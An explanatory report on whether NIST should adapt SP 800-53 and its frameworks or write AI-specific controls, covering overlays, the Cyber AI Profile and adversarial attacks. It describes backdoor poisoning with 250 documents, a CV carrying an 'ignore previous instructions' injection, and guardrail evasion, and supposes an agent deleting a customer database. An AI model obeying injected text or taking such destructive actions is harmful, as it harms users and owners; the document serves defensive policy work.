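# NIST and AI security: adapting existing cybersecurity frameworks or writing AI-specific controls

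## NIST's security documents and what adapting them means

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, standards and technical guidelines. Its computer-security publications describe how an organisation can find its risks, choose safeguards and check that the safeguards work. US federal agencies have to follow some of these publications, and many companies use them by choice. NIST designed most of them for ordinary software. It now has to decide whether organisations can secure AI systems with the existing safeguards, explained and adjusted for AI, or need new safeguards written specifically for AI.

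What "adapting" amounts to depends on the document one starts from, because NIST publishes several kinds and they do different jobs.

### Outcomes, controls and baselines

A framework is the most general kind of NIST security document. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF 2.0), which NIST released in February 2024, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve and groups them under six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and who is accountable for cybersecurity risk. Identify covers knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover noticing an attack, acting on it and restoring what it damaged. One outcome under Protect is that the organisation authenticates its users, services and hardware. Each organisation chooses how to do this, so a bank might issue smart cards while a school uses passwords.

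To work out how to achieve the CSF's outcomes, an organisation turns to a catalogue of controls, each of which states one safeguard. NIST's catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. The fifth revision sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control. Several families, including Personnel Security, Planning, and Awareness and Training, concern people and paperwork more than machines. NIST also publishes tables that link CSF outcomes to controls in the catalogue, but warns readers not to assume that a linked outcome and control are equivalent.

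NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, offers three starting sets of security controls, called baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, because nobody needs every control in the catalogue. An agency rates how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and uses the baseline that matches the highest of the three ratings. For example, a chatbot on a public website might hold nothing secret but give wrong answers that could cost people a benefit payment. The agency might rate it low for confidentiality and moderate for integrity, and would then start from the moderate baseline.

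The agency next tailors the baseline to the system. It may drop controls that do not apply, substitute compensating controls, fill in details, or add controls from elsewhere in the catalogue. It must account for every control in the baseline and record the reason for any omission in the system's security plan, for a responsible official to approve. NIST also states the assumptions behind the baselines, including that systems are networked, general-purpose and shared by several users. Where an assumption does not hold, NIST calls for further tailoring.

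### One control in detail: AC-7

Control AC-7, on unsuccessful logon attempts, addresses password guessing. It belongs to all three baselines, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a third-party listing of the catalogue.

AC-7 requires a system to limit how many times in a row a user can fail to log on within a given period, and to react automatically when a user exceeds the limit. NIST leaves the numbers blank. The text has brackets reading "organization-defined number" or "organization-defined time period", and each organisation supplies its own values. These blanks are the control's parameters. Some accept any value, while others have a list of options. For the automatic reaction, the options are locking the account for a set time, locking it until an administrator releases it, delaying the next attempt, notifying the administrator, or another action the organisation chooses.

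If an agency sets a limit of five failed login attempts in fifteen minutes, followed by a half-hour lock, those values become part of the control. An assessor then tests whether the system locks the account as the completed statement specifies, and passes or fails the system on that basis.

A discussion follows the requirement. It explains the control but adds no duties, and organisations can use it as they see fit. The discussion for AC-7 explains that automatic locks are usually temporary because an attacker could otherwise cause a permanent denial of service to a legitimate user by typing wrong passwords. It also suggests alternatives, such as a CAPTCHA or accepting logons only from specified internet addresses.

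The entry ends with control enhancements, numbered additions that strengthen the base control or make it more specific. An organisation cannot adopt an enhancement without its base control. AC-7(2) requires wiping a mobile device after too many failed attempts, and AC-7(3) limits attempts to log on with a fingerprint or other biometric. The discussion of AC-7(3) describes biometrics as "probabilistic in nature" and lets the organisation choose a suitable number of attempts for its users. The catalogue therefore already covers a technology whose results are only probably correct, though this is a modest precedent for AI because a fingerprint reader only gives a yes-or-no result.

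### Profiles and overlays

Profiles and overlays are both ready-made selections for a particular sector, technology or purpose. A profile selects and ranks the outcomes of a framework, while an overlay selects and adjusts controls.

NIST has one project of each kind for AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* describes a Community Profile, which is a profile based on the CSF for many organisations with a shared concern. The draft is numbered NIST IR 8596 and titled Cyber AI Profile. The other project, described in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, started in 2025 under the name COSAiS and is meant to produce a series of overlays for different uses of AI.

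NIST's *Overlay Overview* states that an overlay may be a "fully specified set of controls, control enhancements, and other supporting information". An organization can derive one by tailoring a baseline or write one independently of any baseline. Usually, an overlay is a tailored baseline that somebody has published for reuse. For example, an overlay for chatbots would save each agency from tailoring a baseline for its own chatbot from scratch.

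A profile can give high priority to authenticating a company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by using other software), but it does not give an assessor a number to check. An overlay can, because its controls have parameters.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, comes from a separate line of work. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then directed NIST to carry out the 2020 act's activities, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*.

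The AI RMF is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and it covers harm to individuals and society as well as to the organisation itself. Security is one concern in it beside safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and plain reliability. Its four functions are easiest to see in a case. Imagine an employer that wants a model to sort job applications:

- **Govern:** the employer decides who answers for the model and under what policies.
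- **Map:** it works out what the model is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong.
- **Measure:** it tests for those problems, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants or by trying to manipulate the model with a doctored CV.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to treat first, and when to withdraw the model.

The AI RMF lists outcomes rather than security controls. Measure 2.7, for example, is that an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. A firm could truthfully say it had done so after a month of test attacks on its model or after an afternoon's review, because the outcome has no parameters to fill in and no baseline that sets a minimum. The AI RMF can help an organisation see that it has a security problem, but the organisation has to look elsewhere for the safeguard. NIST concedes in the same document that existing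 frameworks do not fully cover some attacks on machine learning, and the case for new controls starts there.

### Who has to use SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is mandatory for federal information systems. NIST gives two legal grounds for this. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires minimum controls to protect federal information and systems, and Circular A-130 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets the policy that agencies must follow. In its document on baselines, NIST states the duty more narrowly, saying that agencies must implement a minimum set of controls selected from the SP 800-53 catalogue. Not every control in the catalogue belongs to a baseline, so if NIST added a control for AI, the addition alone would not oblige every agency to use it.

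Federal systems include any system that a contractor or another organisation operates on an agency's behalf. A company that runs a chatbot for a federal department therefore comes under the rule, but the rule doesn't apply when the company sells the same chatbot to a retailer. National security systems fall outside the FISMA requirements and have their own guidance. NIST encourages state, local and tribal governments and private firms to consider the controls, but their use is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

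The White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on September 29, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" (AI) with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in official material but does not immediately change which technologies federal law covers. In response, NIST renamed COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, and the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. Publications issued before the order keep their titles and wording.

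### Three grades of change

A proposal to adapt SP 800-53 to AI can require very different amounts of new writing. There are three grades of adaptation, each illustrated here with an invented example based on AC-7.

1. **Explaining an unchanged control.** The requirement stays as it is, and NIST adds text on how it applies to AI. A note might say that an AI agent logging on to a database counts as a "user" under AC-7.
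2. **Tailoring.** Someone sets parameters, changes a control's wording, or adds an existing control from outside the baseline. An overlay might allow a person five failed logons and an agent only two, on the grounds that software holding the right password has no reason to mistype it.
3. **Writing a control that the catalogue lacks.** AC-7 counts failed logons. No value of its parameters would make it count a logged-on user's attempts to talk a language model out of its instructions. If NIST wanted a limit on those, it would have to write one. A new enhancement belongs in this grade too, since it also adds a requirement that did not exist before.

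The first grade, explanation, takes the least work and is the weakest. Assessors test a system against the completed control statement, and the discussion is only informational. An explanation can change how people read AC-7, which may help a good deal if nobody had thought of agents as users, but it sets no stricter limit than the requirement already does. Tailoring and new controls both change what the assessor tests. Before a new control enters the catalogue, it must go through the public review that NIST requires for any proposed modification, partly for stability.

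The borders between the grades are somewhat blurred. NIST uses "tailoring" more broadly than the second grade does, since its list of tailoring activities includes supplying information on how to implement a control, which may be only explanation. At the other end, someone could reword AC-7 so heavily that it covered attempts to manipulate a model and still call that tailoring, though little of the original control would remain except its number.

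Other organisations already annotate the catalogue for their own fields. The Aerospace Corporation's *AC-7* reproduces the requirement unchanged and adds a field for guidance on spacecraft, though the entry for this control is "NA". NIST also revises the catalogue itself, and it has no rule against writing new controls, including for AI. Its minor release of SP 800-53 on August 27, 2025, updated the discussion of six controls and enhancements, revised one existing enhancement, and added a new control, SA-24, and two new enhancements.

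This is why "adapted" and "AI-specific" are poor names for opposite sides. An overlay that applies only to AI agents is AI-specific, even if every control in it is an old one with new parameters. Such an overlay could also include new controls, though NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* mentions only explanation and tailoring: selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them, supplementing them with guidance and setting their parameters. But NIST built its 2015 guide to supply-chain risk, SP 800-161, as an overlay on SP 800-53 and added a family of controls on provenance that the catalogue did not then have. Provenance has since become a control in the catalogue, SR-4.

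A single overlay can thus contain all three grades, and it could satisfy both people who want "AI-specific controls" and people who want to "adapt what exists". They can still disagree about whether a control already in the catalogue, once explained or tailored, would stop a particular attack.

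## Attacks on AI systems and the case for AI-specific controls

In an appendix to *AI RMF 1.0* that compares the risks of AI with those of traditional software, NIST conceded that existing frameworks and guidance are "unable to" comprehensively address attacks on machine learning, including evasion, model extraction and membership inference. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make the model produce a wrong output. Model extraction means using a model's answers to work out how it is built, and membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.

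NIST also listed reasons AI is harder to secure than other software. A deliberate or accidental change during training can fundamentally alter how the system performs. Testers have trouble deciding what to test. An organisation may also rely on a model that somebody else trained outside the organisation's security controls.

NIST's admission covers only guidance from before January 2023, and the word "comprehensively" means that this guidance could still help in part. In the same appendix, NIST suggests that organisations consider the Cybersecurity Framework and similar documents to reduce AI security risks. So NIST already held in 2023 that the old frameworks help with AI but do not fully cover its security risks. It did not specify whether to fill the gap with new controls or better explanations of old ones.

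### How NIST sorts the attacks

NIST first published a guide to these attacks in January 2024, as AI 100-2. The second edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and ways to mitigate them. It leaves out attacks on the platforms that models run on, which it classifies as traditional cybersecurity. Its list is therefore a fair guide to what is new about attacking AI, but it doesn't show how often attackers use these methods instead of conventional ones such as stealing passwords.

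NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* treats predictive AI, which labels or scores things, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. It classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. A spam filter, for example, is predictive AI. During training, a spammer can poison the filter by sending messages that it will learn from, a type of attack researchers described as early as 2008. After deployment, the spammer can only reword messages and see which ones get through.

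NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. A spammer might attack the filter's availability by making it block so much legitimate mail that the office turns it off. Getting one scam past the filter would violate its integrity, and learning something about the mail it trained on would compromise privacy. For generative AI, the paper adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the developer put on the model.

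The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities, from control of the training data or source code down to query access, the ability to send the model inputs and read its answers. An attacker with full knowledge of the system mounts a white-box attack, one with little or no knowledge mounts a black-box attack, and gray-box attacks fall in between. These distinctions show defenders which access to take away. For example, a typical backdoor attack, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a hidden signal, requires control of both the training data and the inputs in use, so denying the attacker either one would stop it.

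Each attack also has an identifier. Evasion is NISTAML.022 and membership inference is NISTAML.033, where 02 stands for integrity violations and 03 for privacy compromises. However, data poisoning keeps its availability number, NISTAML.013, even when the attacker's goal is to violate integrity. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, NIST gave several purposes for the index, including precise references to attacks and help for companies that build compliance-checking products. A buyer can hold a vendor to a promise of protection from NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, more easily than to one about "prompt attacks", which could mean many things. Overlay writers can also map controls to the identifiers, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) lists AI 100-2 as the publication directly related to the overlay project.

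NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on November 9, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft still sorts attacks by stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge (Hamin et al., 2026). It focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index for them (NIST, 2026). Like the earlier editions, it is meant to inform other standards, so someone else has to turn its attacks and mitigations into requirements that an assessor can check.

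### Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. A classifier learns a boundary between categories from its training examples, and a small change to an input near that boundary can move it into the wrong category. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system, so the camera works, the code runs as written, and a log would show a normal sign reading.

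In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the model's training data or the model itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much text an attacker would have to plant to create a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues used a fixed number of documents instead.

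The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

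To test this, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much it raised the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

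An attacker who can get 250 web pages into a training set may therefore be able to plant a backdoor, at least in models of these sizes. Anthropic notes that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. But the team found the same pattern when they used a trigger to make an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what a real attacker might want. They planted that backdoor during fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, where it is less clear that an outsider could access the data.

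Privacy attacks extract information that the model's owner did not mean to release. Models often make more confident predictions about records they trained on than about new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a record was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Encryption doesn't solve this. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even if a developer keeps the data confidential throughout training, people who query the finished model can still extract some of it. Model extraction also works through queries, but it targets the model itself, which may have been expensive to build.

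Prompt injection affects systems built on language models. In a direct attack, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker places the text in material that the system will read later. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The candidate's only access to the system is through the job application.

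### The argument for new controls

These attacks suggest an argument that NIST needs to write AI-specific controls. Existing controls rely on organisations keeping attackers out and repairing known flaws. But these attacks arrive through channels that the system has to keep open, such as prompts and training data, and they exploit learned behaviour that can't be patched like a line of code.

The claim about open channels is right about prompts and queries, since a chatbot that accepts no text is useless. It is weaker for training data, because developers can choose which web pages to accept and record where their data came from. Other systems also have open channels, such as mail servers that have to accept mail from strangers, but bad messages to an AI system are harder to recognise. David C warns against filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker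 can reword the same request in endless ways.

### Why nobody can patch prompt injection like SQL injection

The best support for the claim that learned behaviour can't be patched is an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases.

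SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website might build a query by pasting a visitor's input directly into a command. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types SQL where the site expects a surname, for example, and the database runs it. The attacker can then perhaps copy or change all the data. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. SQL injection caused a decade of breaches, but it is now rare in websites.

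Prompt injection differs from this mistake, despite the resemblance, because a language model has no separate place for data such as the surname. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to prioritise their instructions, and David C agrees that such methods make attacks harder. However, they don't create a built-in separation between instructions and data. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix. That judgement is based on how current language models work and could change if developers build them differently.

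The other attacks may be easier to repair, because a developer can partly patch a model by retraining it. In another of their experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they could not find a general rule for this. A programmer can inspect a parameterised query and know that it is safe, whereas a retrained model only misbehaves less often, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check even that.

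### What existing controls would still do

The claim that existing controls assume otherwise is the weakest part of the argument. Some do, such as AC-7, which counts failed logons, though the job applicant with the doctored CV never logs on. But David C's main advice is to rely on safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, so a model that reads email from strangers should have no access to tools that a stranger may not use. SP 800-53 has a family of controls for this, called access control. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces.

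With these safeguards, an injection can still succeed but achieves little, which may be good enough for an email assistant. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Limiting privileges does much less against evasion and membership inference, because the model's answer itself causes the harm. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is using only the permissions it needs to drive. The hospital's model leaks a diagnosis by answering a question it was built to answer. The case for new controls is therefore stronger for these attacks than for prompt injection against agents, even though prompt injection gets more attention. For poisoning, the case is somewhere in between. The catalogue already has a provenance control, SR-4, which an organisation might extend to training data, but knowing where 250 web pages came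 from does not reveal what a model learned from them.

A new control would also have to require something developers can do. Vassilev and colleagues describe most mitigations as empirical and limited, and warn that new attack techniques may defeat them. NIST could require developers to test a model for evasion before release and regularly afterward, but it could not yet require them to make the model immune.

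### The June 2026 proof

NIST has since argued that AI systems cannot, even in principle, be made immune to attacks, at least those made through prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced the proof on June 9.

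Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, C, that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement T about the prompts a policy forbids that the checker can never confirm, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The proof starts from the fact that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by putting a harmless request in front of it. For a large number n, let T be the statement that every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Now suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first x for which the checker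 confirms T. Writing n into this program takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. If it printed an x, it would contradict the confirmed statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. So the checker can never confirm T for any forbidden prompt, although T is true for infinitely many of them.

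This version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Real models accept a limited amount of text at a time, and Vassilev gives a second version for them. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible adversarial prompts, and that the system has every algorithm that outputs strings up to the limit.

Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it. This goes beyond the checker's limitation, which is that it can't confirm how short a program could produce the prompt. A guardrail can block the prompt without knowing this. For example, a filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but nothing would evade it. Attacks that have already succeeded are better evidence for the practical conclusion. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and describes tricks that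 range from extreme politeness to pictures made of keyboard characters.

Even on Vassilev's own reading, the result does not favour AI-specific controls over adapted ones. The definition of guardrails covers everything from filters on a model's output to network protections, so the conclusion would apply to a new list of AI controls as much as to SP 800-53. It counts against any fixed list that an organisation implements once and then considers finished. Vassilev recommends that "red teams" (testers who play the attacker) constantly search for new adversarial prompts, and that organisations regularly update their guardrails and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. Much of this is familiar, since the Cybersecurity Framework already has functions called Detect, Respond and Recover, but the red team's prompts and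 the skills needed to write them would be new.

### A separate set of AI controls

NIST could also leave SP 800-53 alone and write a separate list of controls for AI. David C matches the NCSC's advice to one such list, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223), from the European standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Some are plainly about AI, such as documenting data, models and prompts, but others would suit almost any software, such as training staff, securing the infrastructure and the supply chain, installing updates, and monitoring the system's behaviour.

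A company with no federal customers may like having everything about AI in one short document, without having to learn the 20 control families in SP 800-53. A federal agency would benefit less, because it would still have to apply SP 800-53 to the same system. It would have to document its staff training both under the catalogue's Awareness and Training family and under the AI list, and an assessor would check both. A table linking the two lists could save some of that work, but someone would have to correct it whenever either list changed. Stakeholders have told NIST that they would rather not have another framework.

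## The case for building on existing frameworks and the draft Cyber AI Profile

Calls to avoid another framework date from the start of NIST's work on the Cyber AI Profile. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025 and held a public workshop on it on April 3 at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *NIST launches work to develop artificial intelligence profile of cybersecurity framework* (Friedman, 2025) reported that, according to Katerina Megas of NIST, stakeholders' written comments on the paper urged the agency to "not reinvent the wheel" and to extend existing frameworks to risks specific to AI. But the concept paper had already proposed profiles of NIST's existing frameworks, so the commenters were responding to a plan for adaptation, not choosing between adaptation and a new set of controls.

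NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* also records "significant emphasis" on supplementing traditional measures with ones tailored to AI. Participants suggested signing models cryptographically so that buyers can check whether someone has altered them. They also wanted to secure feedback loops, in which a model's outputs become its training data, and to include reverting a poisoned model to an earlier version in incident plans. NIST's formal report on the workshop, IR 8578, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Snyder and Patrick, 2026), came out sixteen months later.

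Victoria Pillitteri, who leads the NIST team that writes risk guidance under FISMA, announced a second project soon after the workshop. In NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI*, she wrote that people also wanted practical help with implementation. Following the advice to build on existing frameworks, NIST would create overlays from SP 800-53 controls while it developed the profile.

### Choosing between the CSF and the AI RMF

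The concept paper raised the possibility of profiles of both the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and the AI RMF. Participants in the April workshop agreed to start with the CSF. They wanted a profile that would suit organisations of different sizes and risk tolerances and reduce redundancy across frameworks.

Another reason to start with the CSF is that the AI RMF refers readers to it, and to other NIST tools, for cybersecurity risks, as Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. A security profile of the AI RMF might therefore send a security team back to the document it already uses. The drawback is that the draft Cyber AI Profile covers only cybersecurity. If someone poisons a hiring model so that it rejects older applicants, the draft can help the employer deal with the poisoning but not with the discrimination.

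NIST started with the CSF, but in September 2025 it still described a security profile of the AI RMF as planned. In late November 2026, the NCCoE's project list, *All Projects*, included the Cyber AI Profile but no counterpart for the AI RMF. NIST is also revising the AI RMF under the White House's AI Action Plan. That may explain the delay, since a profile of the old text would soon need rewriting.

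### NIST's argument in three premises

NIST has made its case for adaptation in pieces, across blog posts and drafts. Put together, they amount to an argument with three premises:

1. The controls that protect an AI system are largely the ones that protect any software.
2. Organisations already run these controls and can assess them.
3. The SP 800-53 catalogue is flexible enough for what is new about AI.

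The comments NIST has received and its own description of AI's weaknesses are enough to test the first two premises, but testing the third requires writing overlays.

### Premise one: the same controls as for other software

Pillitteri comes close to stating the first premise by saying that "in many aspects" the controls for AI are no different from those for any type of software, so NIST has no need to repeat them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April 2026 working session on the draft Profile, gives the example of encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which is no different from encrypting other stored data.

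One of the comments in the same essay contradicts this, arguing that large language models involve prompt attacks, training-data risks and weights that attackers can extract or steal, and that these "exceed standard controls". Both sides mention weights. NIST is right about theft of the file, since encryption protects against a thief who copies it. But encryption does nothing against model extraction, because the model has to keep answering queries, so the commenter is right about that risk.

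NIST can reply that "in many aspects" does not mean in all. Pillitteri wants the overlays to cover only the controls that need special treatment for AI, and protection against extraction would be among them. The premise then holds, but only as a claim about how many controls carry over. That doesn't mean those controls stop an equally large share of attacks. A company with every ordinary control in place can still have its model extracted through its own public interface.

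### Premise two: programmes that organisations already run

Megas and colleagues assume that users of the Profile already have a cybersecurity programme. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, heads of security are already busy with current operations. A team that already manages passwords and accounts can add AI agents to that work more easily than it can start a second programme.

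However, an organization can run a control without knowing whether it works on AI. Megas and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that AI has vulnerabilities that are harder to identify, verify, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data. The project overview adds that cybersecurity staff and AI staff have little training in common. An assessor who can check an account lockout may not know how to test an image classifier for evasion.

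Incident response has a similar gap. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and others told NIST about agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that FISMA and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Suppose an agent with valid credentials misreads an instruction and deletes a customer database. Nobody broke in and the agent passed every access check, so a security team that looks for intruders might treat the deletion as an ordinary software fault.

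The draft Profile would help that team somewhat. For incidents involving AI, it suggests reducing the model's access, finding the problem in the logs and restoring a stable version. But the team will follow such a plan only if it recognises that it has an incident. NIST can revise its own guide, but only Congress can change the wording of FISMA.

The best reply to both objections is that new controls would not make models easier to assess. If NIST wrote a control requiring a model to resist evasion, assessors would have the same trouble checking it. They can more easily check the safeguards around the model, such as whether an agent has its own account, what that account may do and whether the logs record its actions. This is a good argument against expecting much from new controls, but it doesn't show that organisations can already assess AI. The second premise holds for the safeguards around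 a model but not for much of the model's own behaviour. NIST seems to accept this. In June 2026, it presented its proof about guardrails as support for a "transition" to continuous monitoring and updating, which suggests that organisations were not already doing this.

### How the draft Profile works

NIST released the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. The draft has three focus areas. Secure is about protecting an organisation's AI systems, including their data and supply chains. Attacks on AI itself, such as poisoning and prompt injection, mostly belong in this area. Defend is about using AI for cybersecurity, for example to pick out the real threats from thousands of alerts. Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails, which even an organisation with no AI would need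 to do.

The CSF divides its six functions into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each stating one outcome. Megas and colleagues keep the CSF's wording for all 106 and add general considerations about AI to each, followed by considerations and a proposed priority for each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which they say does not mean low. They describe the ranking as subjective. Where they found nothing specific to AI, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

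Subcategory PR.AA-01, under Protect, shows how this works. Its outcome is that the organisation manages identities and credentials for authorised users, services and hardware. The general advice is to give AI systems unique, traceable identities, and the three focus areas then add the following:

| Focus area | Priority | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need their own accounts, and the organisation must be able to trace actions back to them. |
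| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logons that older rules might miss. Defensive agents need traceable identities too. |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but matter more because AI makes it easier for attackers to obtain credentials. |

A high priority therefore doesn't mean an organisation has to do anything new. Under Thwart, the advice is to do the usual things promptly.

The six subcategories on identity and access, which include PR.AA-01, offer a rough check on the first premise. Under Secure, four of the six have only the standard phrase, and the two with AI-specific advice concern credentials and permissions. Under Thwart, all six have the standard phrase. This supports NIST's view that much carries over, although it reflects the drafters' judgement rather than a test. The general considerations also add advice on AI agents to one of the four that have only the standard phrase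 under Secure. For another of those four, on authentication, the draft lists AC-7, the control on failed logons, without extending it to someone's repeated attempts to manipulate a model.

The Profile falls in the first grade of change, explanation, because it alters neither the CSF's outcomes nor the controls in SP 800-53. It lists 14 controls for PR.AA-01, copied from NIST's existing table linking the CSF to SP 800-53. Its priorities go a little further, since they set out what an organisation should do first.

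### The January workshop and the spring sessions

NIST discussed the draft at a second workshop in January 2026. IR 8607, its report on the event (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), lists stability over time, a consistent AI taxonomy and specific risk-based guidance among the main themes. According to NIST, participants generally supported the Profile. They asked NIST to leave out guidelines that were too specific, because these would soon go out of date, but also asked for use cases and worked examples. They thought the Profile was on track to give industries a common vocabulary, though the draft deliberately leaves "AI" undefined and its glossary is still empty.

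NIST also had to address more than 1,400 comments from 144 submissions. Over half of the comments were technical remarks on individual subcategories. NIST set out its preferred responses for three online sessions in April and May.

NIST preferred to drop the priorities to keep the Profile stable. A hospital and a shop may need different ones, other CSF profiles might rank the same outcome differently, and today's AI priorities may soon be normal business practice. These are fair reasons, but NIST's project overview also says that heads of security could benefit from prioritisation. Without the priorities, they would have to work through 106 outcomes and decide where to start.

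NIST considered replacing the priorities with a rating of how far AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones (minimal, significant or substantial), but did not do so. The ratings would have been the most direct evidence so far of how much of AI security NIST considers new for each outcome.

NIST preferred to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous, with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". The new phrase is more modest, because failing to identify a special risk does not establish that ordinary practice is enough. Yet in its preferred definition of the phrase, NIST still calls the existing programme "sufficient for AI systems", within acceptable risk, so the disputed claim would move from the table to the definition.

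The second session covered AI agents. Some commenters wanted a separate section on them, and the Technology Policy Institute lists an agent-specific profile or overlay among the most common requests in the March filings. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for that session recommends adding advice on agents only to selected subcategories, to keep the Profile technology-neutral and easier to apply. These additions could include short-lived credentials, human approval for high-risk actions and a way to shut an agent down. NIST preferred to handle zero trust, an approach in which an organisation trusts no user, device or agent by default, in the same way.

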